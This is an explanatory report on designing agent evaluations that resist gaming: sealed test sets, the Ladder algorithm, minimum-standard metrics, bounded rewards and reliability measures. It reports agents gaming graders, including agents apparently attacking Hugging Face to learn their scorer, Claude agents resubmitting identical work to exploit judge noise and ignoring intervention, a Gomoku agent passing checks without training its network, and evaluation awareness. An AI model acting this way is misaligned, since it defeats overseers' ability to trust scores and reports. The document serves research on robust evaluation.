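With a step of five points, the algorithm can publish only about 20 different scores, however many submissions arrive. Its worst error grows roughly as (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), far more slowly with *k* than the √(*k*/*n*) of an ordinary leaderboard. The tradeoff is that contestants get no score for an entry that doesn't set a record.

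A second version sets the step automatically, based on how much two submissions' results differ from item to item. For two independent variants with 60% pass rates and 200 items, the step is about five percentage points. Blum and Hardt call this rule a heuristic, but it withstood their attack, and on the Kaggle contest it produced almost the same rankings as the site's own method.

The Ladder doesn't remove the luck in picking the best of 50 variants. It could publish the 68% in the worked example, and the team would need a fresh set to find that the true rate was 60%. Blum and Hardt prove that an error of order √(log *k*/*n*), for *k* submissions and *n* test items, is unavoidable even when contestants choose all their submissions in advance. With 200 items and a five-point step, their upper bound on the Ladder's error is more than 65 points. For a small team, the Ladder is therefore a sensible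 way to release less information, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

Agents can also run as many copies, which makes the problem harder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Copies that share notes should therefore count as one participant.

### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

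Some developers want to use a hidden test as a training reward, which requires consulting it repeatedly. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) work out when such a reward can be trusted. Their reward is based on compression progress, an old proposal to reward an agent whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting data. In their version, the data comes from a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent cannot choose or alter and can learn about only through the scores released to it.

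If *E*(*t*) is the prediction error on the audit after step *t*, the reward for that step is *E*(*t* − 1) − *E*(*t*), which is negative when the error rises. Over *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to *E*(0) − *E*(*T*), the improvement from start to finish. An agent therefore gains no net reward by getting worse and then recovering.

A real audit has finitely many items, so it can only estimate a model's error. Let *Δ* be the largest gap between the estimated and true error for any model the agent could reach. The total reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2*Δ*, because the estimates at the start and end can each be off by up to *Δ*. This limit does not grow with the number of steps.

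The same calculation applies to a failure rate. With 50 variants fixed in advance and 200 items, *Δ* is 13.8 points, so the apparent improvement could exceed the real one by up to 28 points. If the agent can respond to its scores, *Δ* has to cover every version of the agent that could result, so the much larger margins for adaptive choice apply again. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the bound is useless for a model large enough to memorise the audit.

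They tested small models on grid puzzles, dropping one condition at a time. The figures below are in units of prediction error, which they capped at about 4.6 per prediction.

| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Setbacks count against the agent | Cycling between better and worse states earned 1.42, while the actual change was −0.07 |
| The audit is fixed, and the agent does not choose the data | Rewards reached about 29 to 30, against a true improvement of about 0.7 |
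| The audit is too large to memorise | After training on a 24-item audit, apparent progress was 2.39 while performance on fresh items fell by 1.50 |
| The released scores reveal little | After 8,000 queries to a 200-item audit, apparent progress exceeded true progress by 3.24, twice the limit of 1.64 |

For the last problem, they tried four ways of releasing less information about the score. Scoring each query on a fresh random part of the audit cut the excess to 1.37, which is below the limit but still large. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single final score all cut it to zero. But rounding has to be coarse, because Blum and Hardt's attack works on scores rounded to steps of 1/√*n* (about seven points for 200 items) or finer. A bigger audit also helped, since the attack always succeeded with up to 800 items and never with 3,200 or more.

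Models trained with the sealed-audit reward did modestly better, reaching 38.7% accuracy against 37.6% for models that practised all puzzle types equally. The accounting rule is more useful than the training method. For the research agent, it means measuring every version against the same fixed starting point and recording losses as well as gains.

### Two sets and a budget of queries

In practice, an operator can get most of the protection by keeping two sets of test items. The development set provides feedback. The sealed set, whose scores the operator withholds from the agent and consults rarely, is for decisions. For the research agent, the procedure would be:

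1. **Split the topics before development starts.** The operator draws both sets from real user requests and keeps topics that rely on the same sources together, so that preparing for one set does not help with the other.
2. **Give full feedback on the development set.** The agent and its developers can see every verdict and the judge's reasons as often as they like. Nobody presents the resulting score as a measure of quality.
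3. **Choose the best variant on the development set.** All 50 variants compete there, and only the winner goes on to the sealed set. Because the sealed set played no part in the choice, its score doesn't include the winner's luck.
4. **Ask the sealed set a yes-or-no question.** The operator writes it down beforehand, for example whether the pass rate exceeds a certain figure. The answer goes to whoever decides on the release and never serves as a training reward.
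5. **Set a budget and log every query.** With 800 sealed topics and four yes-or-no decisions, the counting bound guarantees a margin of 6.3 points across all four. Releasing exact scores instead would almost double it, to 12 points. Every team and every copy of the agent draws on the same budget, and a repeat after a bug fix counts as a query.
6. **Replace the sealed set when the budget runs out.** Its topics can join the development set. If the development score has risen much more than the sealed one, the developers have probably been fitting the test. The agents in *AgentSWE* showed this pattern.

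These margins only account for random variation in which topics are included in the set. If the judge makes mistakes, the scores on a sealed set will contain them too, and finding them requires a human audit.

### What secrecy cannot do

An agent can still form beliefs about its grader when the items and scores are hidden. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an extreme example. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

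Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They had found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The details are tentative because the investigators had six days on site and analysed the transcripts largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

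Withholding the details of the scorer gave the agents something to investigate. But disclosing them would not have been safe either, because the agents would have learned that the scorer accepted their improper answers. OpenAI needed solvable tasks and a scorer that checked how the agents had solved them.

Training can make a model more responsive to what it believes about a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other read that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. With a late version of OpenAI's o3, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the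 other copy. With an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, so these rates do not describe released models. Anthropic reports that its released model Claude Opus 4.8 tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that six models' internal activity differs between test and real-use prompts. It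 also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models in its environments very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, though they may have noticed more often than they mentioned it. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, its sealed score can accurately measure its behaviour in the test but misrepresent how it behaves in everyday work.

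Drawing the sealed topics from real requests and presenting them in the usual format makes them harder to recognise. An operator can also check how recognisable they are, using the method Li and colleagues released as an open tool. The real transcripts used for comparison should come from the same model family as the agent, because Li and colleagues found that some models' transcripts of real use seemed more test-like than others'.

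### Can others check a secret test?

Outsiders have good reason to distrust a score from a test they cannot see. The items may be faulty or unusually easy, and the operator could replace them after a bad result. But publishing a test does not guarantee its quality, as the weak tests in Terminal-Bench show.

Most of an evaluation can be public, since only the hidden data and the random seed need to stay secret. The operator can publish how it chose the items, its scoring code, its decision rule and a count of the queries so far. Before testing begins, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden data, a short code that would change if anyone altered an item. When the operator retires the data and publishes the items, anyone can check them against the fingerprint and look for faults. Kaggle keeps even less secret. It publishes the test inputs but withholds the answers, and it ranks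 the final entries on a part of the test that never contributed to the public scores.

While a set is still in use, outside inspectors can examine it on agreed terms. METR's investigation shows how this can work with confidential material. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to state whether anything important was missing. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admits that it made some decisions about the report partly to keep companies willing to cooperate. An operator that wants outsiders to trust its sealed score could let them choose the inspector.

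## Setting minimum standards in place of scores to maximise

Restricting what an agent can access and learn makes a judge's errors harder to find. But if a higher score always counts as better, the agent gains from finding them, even when its work is already good enough. An operator can remove much of that gain by setting a minimum standard and giving no credit for exceeding it.

### What "floor" and "ceiling" mean

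Here, a ceiling metric is a score for which higher always counts as better. A floor metric is a minimum that must be met, and work that exceeds it earns nothing extra. Both words have other uses in evaluation. Some researchers call chance performance the floor of a test and expert human performance its ceiling. A "ceiling effect" occurs when a test is so easy that most systems get nearly full marks. In work on training, a ceiling can also be an upper limit on the reward.

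With a ceiling metric, the agent's objective is:

maximise *M*(*x*)

Here *x* is the agent's work and *M* is its score. With floors, the objective becomes:

maximise *U*(*x*) subject to *M*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every *i*

Each *M*ᵢ is a separate measure, such as the number of supported claims in a brief, and *t*ᵢ is its threshold. *U* is whatever the operator still wants more of, such as speed. If the operator wants nothing more, *U* is constant and all work that meets every threshold counts as equally good.

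Training usually requires a single number, so developers often use a capped reward, min(*M*, *t*), which rises with the score *M* until it reaches the threshold *t* and then stays flat. Adding up several capped rewards is weaker than requiring the agent to meet every minimum, because the agent can neglect one requirement and still earn the reward for the others.

An operator can also change what the metric counts. "At most 5% unsupported claims" is already a threshold, but an agent can meet it by submitting an almost empty brief. "At least 15 supported claims" prevents this by counting verified work instead of faults. The research agent needs this change as well as the switch from a score to a threshold, which reduces the incentive to chase extreme values.

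### What a cap removes

Suppose a good brief scores 80 out of 100, and a brief with a certain phrase scores 100 because of an error in the judge. If the highest score wins, an agent that already writes good briefs gains 20 points by adding the phrase. Capping scores at 80 removes that gain, but an agent whose briefs score 60 can still gain 20 points from the phrase, so it still has an incentive to cheat.

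Caps are useful because very high scores can be especially unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an answer that a scoring model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. The answer was long and full of mathematical steps, but it was wrong and ignored the required format.

A cap helps less when the metric is a poor proxy throughout its range, because an average score then also means little. It also fails if the minimum is so low that bad work meets it. If the operator still rewards some other quantity without limit, the agent can shift its effort to maximising that quantity.

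### How often over-optimisation occurs

The rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed was less pronounced when the scoring model was larger or had more training data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for rewards based on written rubrics, in tests on tasks unlike those in training.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They gave each world a true reward and several proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This over-optimisation was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

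They also derived a rule for stopping early. The developer first estimates how far the proxy could be from the true reward. As training continues, each further change in behaviour adds less proxy reward, and the rule stops training once the gain is so small that the true reward might be falling. This prevented the decline in every experiment, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. If the developer underestimates the gap between the proxy and the true reward, the rule no longer guarantees that the decline will be prevented. Settling for "good enough" therefore makes most sense where a hidden failure would be worse than the lost performance.

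### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained it against a learned scoring model on about 33,000 examples. A separate judge then compared its answers with the answers it gave before this training. The table shows how often the trained model won on a public benchmark, adjusted for length.

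| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The raw score | 0.1% |
| The score clipped to one standard deviation either side of its running average | 0.0% |
| The score rescaled to lie between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| An S-shaped function of the score, between 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

The S-shaped reward is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*₀))), where *r* is the score of the new answer and *r*₀ is the score of a reference answer. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal and flattens as *r* rises further above *r*₀. Clipping probably failed because the permitted range moved up with the scores, so it never set a fixed limit. A simple fixed cap also reduced the damage.

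These figures overstate the benefit of bounded rewards. Bounding hardly improved the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept quality high for longer, which made the choice of when to stop less critical. Fu and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to more stable training, since very large rewards disrupt the component that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with a training algorithm that has no such component, and less evident on one of the four models they tried.

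### Requirements that the agent cannot trade

Many rubrics add up points for separate criteria, so an answer that misses the most important one can make up for it with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much this harmed medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then measured how well the model's answers covered that kind of checklist and how appropriate they were by physicians' criteria not used in training.

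| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, the model raised its score by adding unrequested advice. It wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to only "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Halving the permitted length barely helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

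Partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as strict pass-or-fail thresholds. In all of these methods, no criterion earns points on its own. Models trained with them still scored well below the untrained model. In the grouped versions, the model could still collect points by adding material for another group, and with the rewritten groups its answers were more than three times as long as before training. A language model assigned the appropriateness scores using the physicians' criteria.

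A veto is a simple way to stop the agent making up for a serious fault with high scores elsewhere. In *CARE* (2026), the ordinary score is multiplied by a 1 or 0 for each hard requirement, so breaking any of them reduces the reward to zero. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels the reward only if it is positive. Multiplying a negative score by zero would raise it, which would reward the fault. Avoiding the fault adds nothing to the reward, so the check does not become another score to maximise.

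*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the formula with floors. It draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. As a model writes, the method favours helpful wording while requiring the expected harmlessness score to stay above a threshold. On one dataset, it met that threshold and had a 22.3% margin on helpfulness over a method that maximised a weighted combination of the two scores, though the weighted method scored higher on harmlessness. GPT-4 judged both qualities and helped to set the threshold, so an error in its judgement could affect both the threshold and the result. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

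### Quantilizers

In theory, an agent can also limit how hard it searches for a high score. A quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, ranks a set of ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This makes any option at most 1/*q* times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from the whole set, so the expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times as high, whatever form the harm takes.

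Suppose the research agent writes 100 drafts of each brief, and each draft has a 1% chance of containing a false source that earns full marks from the judge. If the agent submits the highest-scoring draft, it submits a false source about 63% of the time. If it picks at random from the top ten, it does so at most 10% of the time.

A minimum standard gives lower quality than choosing the top score when the judge's errors are unrelated to quality and rarely extreme. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts is then on average 1.8 points better than a typical draft, while a random choice from the ten highest-scoring drafts is only about 1.2 points better.

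A minimum standard can work the same way. If 60% of ordinary drafts meet it and the agent picks one of these at random, the share with a false source rises from 1% to at most 1.7%. This protection depends on the drafts being ordinary, so it does not help if training has already taught the agent to write drafts that fool the judge.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a related method for systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It derives conditions under which favouring high scores too strongly inevitably reduces quality, and adjusts how strongly the system favours them. In its experiments, this adjustment outperformed always keeping the highest-scoring answer.

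### From a limit on faults to a minimum of work

A limit on faults favours short briefs, even when the agent is equally accurate in long ones. Suppose each of the research agent's claims independently has a 95% chance of being supported, and the operator allows at most 5% of the claims in a brief to be unsupported. A brief with one claim passes 95% of the time. A brief with 20 claims can contain one unsupported claim, but passes only 74% of the time.

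*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this behaviour in training, where models reduced their errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. One remedy was to divide the number of claims in an answer by the number in the original model's answer and cap the score at 1, so that shorter answers lost points but longer ones gained nothing.

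Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that counting supported claims creates a different problem. They trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions, and a judge compared each version's answers with the original model's.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
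|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of claims supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding only the share of claims that were supported did not shorten the answers here, although an earlier training stage that selected for the same share had cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. So optimising for the share does push towards shorter answers, but other features of the training can outweigh that. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims made the answers more accurate and more detailed, but the judge rated them lower because they included true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early test, the model answered a question about an immigration lawyer with general facts about immigration law.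 Chen and colleagues used only automated graders, with no human check.

Adding a relevance term to the reward does not help if the term's weight is too small. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), about two fifths of long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and one reward still rose with the number of such claims because its relevance term contributed too little.

Unlimited rewards for finding the right items have a similar effect on tool use. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned rewards for correct tool calls and lost nothing for extra ones. It made about 18 calls per question when three were enough, and ran out of its allowance without answering in 97% of attempts. Once the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the agent made about three and always answered. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same principle to written answers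 by combining coverage of a rubric with the share of statements that are correct and necessary.

For the research agent, the operator could replace "at most 5% unsupported claims" with this standard:

- **Each brief must contain at least 15 supported claims, with at least three for each of five questions.** The client who requests the brief sets the questions, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
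- **A claim counts only if the cited page supports it, it helps to answer the question, and it does not repeat another claim.** Splitting one fact into three sentences earns nothing.
- **If the agent finds too little evidence, it can say so and pass the brief to a person.** Without this option, a question with no good sources would push it to invent some. The person checks that the evidence is really missing, so the agent can't use this as an easy way out.

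The minimum does not stop the agent from adding 30 false claims to its 15 good ones, so the operator can keep the 5% limit as a second condition. The limit can no longer favour an almost empty brief, because such a brief fails the minimum.

### What happened in automated research runs

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three tasks it had given to groups of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasted 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A shared leaderboard showed the agents each submission's score on held-out data, so the held-out set was not sealed.

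In one task, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked, invented concepts. Their score was accuracy on held-out data, and they had to keep the model's coherence from falling below a set minimum. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well.

The team then examined the logs using "check-ins", in which they branched off a copy of an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do. A judge rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intent. Where the rating fell, the team found one agent that had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another that had stopped using the public test and optimised directly for the held-out score. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in the hope of a lucky result. The floor protected coherence,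 but the agents could still gain from chasing accuracy. An agent can lie in a check-in, so this method may miss other cases.

In another task, the agents wrote an evidence-based blog post, which a judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a new high score. They continued even after the researchers intervened. A second run with a different model had much the same result.

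In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Their task was to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further training. After reaching the maximum, they designed harder tests for themselves and used these to improve their methods. A repeat run gave similar results. Arcadia's team thinks the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they had no more points to gain. This supports capping scores, but the evidence comes from one task run twice, and on other tasks an agent might stop at the maximum.

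Noise in the judge's scoring can also help an agent meet a minimum standard. If a bad brief has a 20% chance of passing each time the judge reads it, an agent that can submit it five times will get it through 67% of the time. A minimum standard therefore needs a limit on resubmissions.

### Minimum checks in a game-playing experiment

A developer's small experiment shows how an agent can satisfy a minimum check without doing the assigned task. The agent had to train a neural network to play Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Its score was a weighted win rate against three opponents. The agent scored 99.3% by writing a conventional search program that ignored the network, and it spent no time on training.

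The developer then added two checks in code that the agent could not see or edit. Training had to last at least 30 seconds, and the program had to call the network during play. The agent called the network once and discarded the output. When the developer required at least ten calls over three moves, the agent began to train and use the network properly, and its best score was 26.7%.

The original 99.3% win rate was real, but it measured playing strength, and the developer wanted a trained network. The checks brought the agent's work closer to that goal, although counting calls to the network still doesn't prove that the network affects the moves. A better test would replace the network's answers with random ones and check that the program plays worse. A minimum number of pages opened would have the same weakness for the research agent, because the agent could open pages without using them.

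### Choosing the thresholds

An operator can set the research agent's floors in seven steps:

1. **List what would make a brief unusable.** Each item becomes a floor, such as a missing answer or too few supported claims. Qualities that are merely welcome do not need one.
2. **Compare the measure with human judgement.** *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* grouped responses by harmlessness score and found that over 90% were harmless once the score reached −12, so it set the threshold there. The operator can do the same with briefs that people have graded, as in this invented example:

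| Supported claims | Briefs that people accept |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | 55% |
| 10–14 | 78% |
| 15–19 | 91% |
| 20 or more | 92% |

Acceptance levels off at 15, so 15 is a reasonable minimum. If each row contains 50 of the 200 audited briefs, the rise from 78% to 91% is less than two standard errors, so the operator should combine several months of audits before setting the minimum.

3. **Check that honest work can pass.** The operator applies the floors to good briefs by human researchers. If many fail, the standard is wrong. An impossible standard can also encourage cheating, as it may have done in the attack on Hugging Face.
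4. **Look for the cheapest way to pass.** Someone submits briefs with padding, repeated facts or irrelevant citations. If these pass, the operator should change what the measure counts, because a higher number would only require more padding.
5. **Fix the thresholds before scoring a new version.** If the operator raises the floor to match each new record, the agent again has to keep increasing its score, and the floor has become a ceiling metric.
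6. **Decide how to choose among briefs or versions that pass.** The operator can choose at random or by a quantity that the agent cannot easily manipulate, such as a bill from the model provider. Choosing the highest judge score would bring back the original problem. If the choice depends on cost, the agent has a reason to cut anything that the floors do not protect.
7. **Repeat the comparison with human judgement after the agent has worked under the floors.** The link between supported claims and quality can weaken once the agent aims for 15.

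The operator must also decide whether the minimum applies to every brief or only to the monthly average, since an average can hide very bad briefs. A result close to the minimum needs a statistical margin, which the human audit can supply.

### Two objections to floors

A minimum standard can hide large differences in quality, since two versions of the research agent may both pass even if one produces much better briefs. The operator can still record the full scores on the development set and use them to find faults, as long as it does not reward the agent for them or choose the version with the highest one. Even so, using a minimum standard loses information. If the aim is to find out how much a system can do, as in research on AI capabilities, a score to maximise is the better choice, with the protections that such a score needs. Small differences above the minimum matter less when the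 aim is to decide whether briefs are fit to send to clients.

Another objection is that a minimum standard encourages work that only just meets it. This is true, because an agent that gets no credit for a sixteenth supported claim has no reason to look for one. Measurement errors make the problem worse. If the agent aims exactly at the minimum and the judge's errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of its briefs will fall below the intended standard. The operator should therefore set the minimum at a quality it would be content to receive every time, plus a margin for the judge's error. If clients need better briefs, the operator can raise the minimum at a scheduled review.

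## Measuring the worst runs as well as the best

An agent that meets a minimum standard once may miss it on the next attempt at the same task, so the operator has to decide how to combine the results of several runs. If only the best run counts, an agent that succeeds occasionally can score as well as one that succeeds every time. Requiring every run to succeed rewards the more consistent agent.

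### How much repeated runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. It tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps) and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. An improvement of two or three points measured with one run per version may therefore be noise.

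Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero did not make the runs identical, because servers still introduce small numerical differences during computation. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments), but then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". This led to different first commands, and only one of the repairs worked. Less randomness can also worsen results, as with the model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

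### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks, so the result depends on how the successes are spread. The table compares two versions of the research agent that have the same average.

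| Version of the agent | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every topic | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Always succeeds on half the topics, and 20% of the time on the rest | 60% | 84% | 50% |

An average failure rate of 40% doesn't show how the failures are distributed across topics. If they are concentrated in half the topics, the operator can identify those topics and give them to people, but if every topic fails 40% of the time, no topic can safely be left to the agent. Pass^k also can't be calculated from the average alone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when success rates differ, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power *k*.

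Pass^5 describes repeated runs on one topic. The chance that five briefs on different, randomly chosen topics all succeed is 8% for both versions.

Real agents look more like the uneven version. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The last column shows what pass^5 would be if the agent had the same success rate on every task.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Pass^5 with equal rates |
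|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst case, but its detailed results show that this is the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5. The full range, from pass@5 to pass^5, is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table.

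A stable overall score can also hide tasks whose results vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied, yet the overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the usual estimates are:

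pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs, six of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%. Only four runs failed, so every set of five includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. These estimates are rough for a single task but become useful when averaged over many tasks.

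Earlier attempts must also leave nothing behind that affects later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the research agent keeps notes from its first attempt at a brief, its second attempt is a different test. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting test cases as runs. A program that passes four of its ten tests would then get a pass@5 of 98%, although the agent ran only once.

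Both statistics magnify the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good briefs, independently each time. An agent that always writes good briefs would have a pass^5 of 59%. If the judge also accepts 10% of bad briefs, an agent that never writes a good one would have a pass@5 of 41%. An operator can't interpret either figure without knowing the judge's error rates.

### Twelve measures of reliability

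Repeated success on an unchanged task is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics across four dimensions, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
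| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how serious the violations are |

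The Princeton team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

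Models had different weaknesses. Claude models had particularly good calibration, but many of them, and the Gemini models, took far more actions on hard tasks, which made costs less predictable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled failing tools well, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely.

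The formula for outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure because it counts only successes.

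Neither measure detects cheating, because an agent that can look up the answers will succeed every time. The Princeton team audited its own GAIA set-up and found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answer and often went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The team closed both routes before publishing its final results.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one score but leave safety out, because an average would hide a rare but very harmful failure. They treat safety as a hard constraint, like the minimums an operator might set for a brief. Their results cover only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and they relied on a language model to assess safety violations.

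### When scores reach the ceiling

When the best agents all score near the maximum on a benchmark, accuracy no longer separates them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues studied this problem in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) using CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. Faults in the benchmark had become easier to find as scores rose, because weaker agents had not got far enough to encounter them. The researchers found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could pass by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They corrected or removed these and added new tasks, for a total of 39.

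Scores on the corrected version were still close to the maximum. The best of 20 agents solved all 39 tasks, and five others solved 38. The 95% confidence intervals were 91–100% for the leader and 87–99.5% for the other five, so the one-task difference is weak evidence that the leader is better.

Agents with the same accuracy still differed in cost and in which tasks they failed. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort for the same 97.4% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The researchers also ran five agents repeatedly and asked how confident they were. The agents reported 32% confidence on average but succeeded 93% of the time.

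More accurate agents were also more consistent in that sample of five, whereas Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones. A ceiling effect may explain the difference. When an agent succeeds in nearly every run, its results can't vary much, so high accuracy brings high consistency.

### The worst category of task

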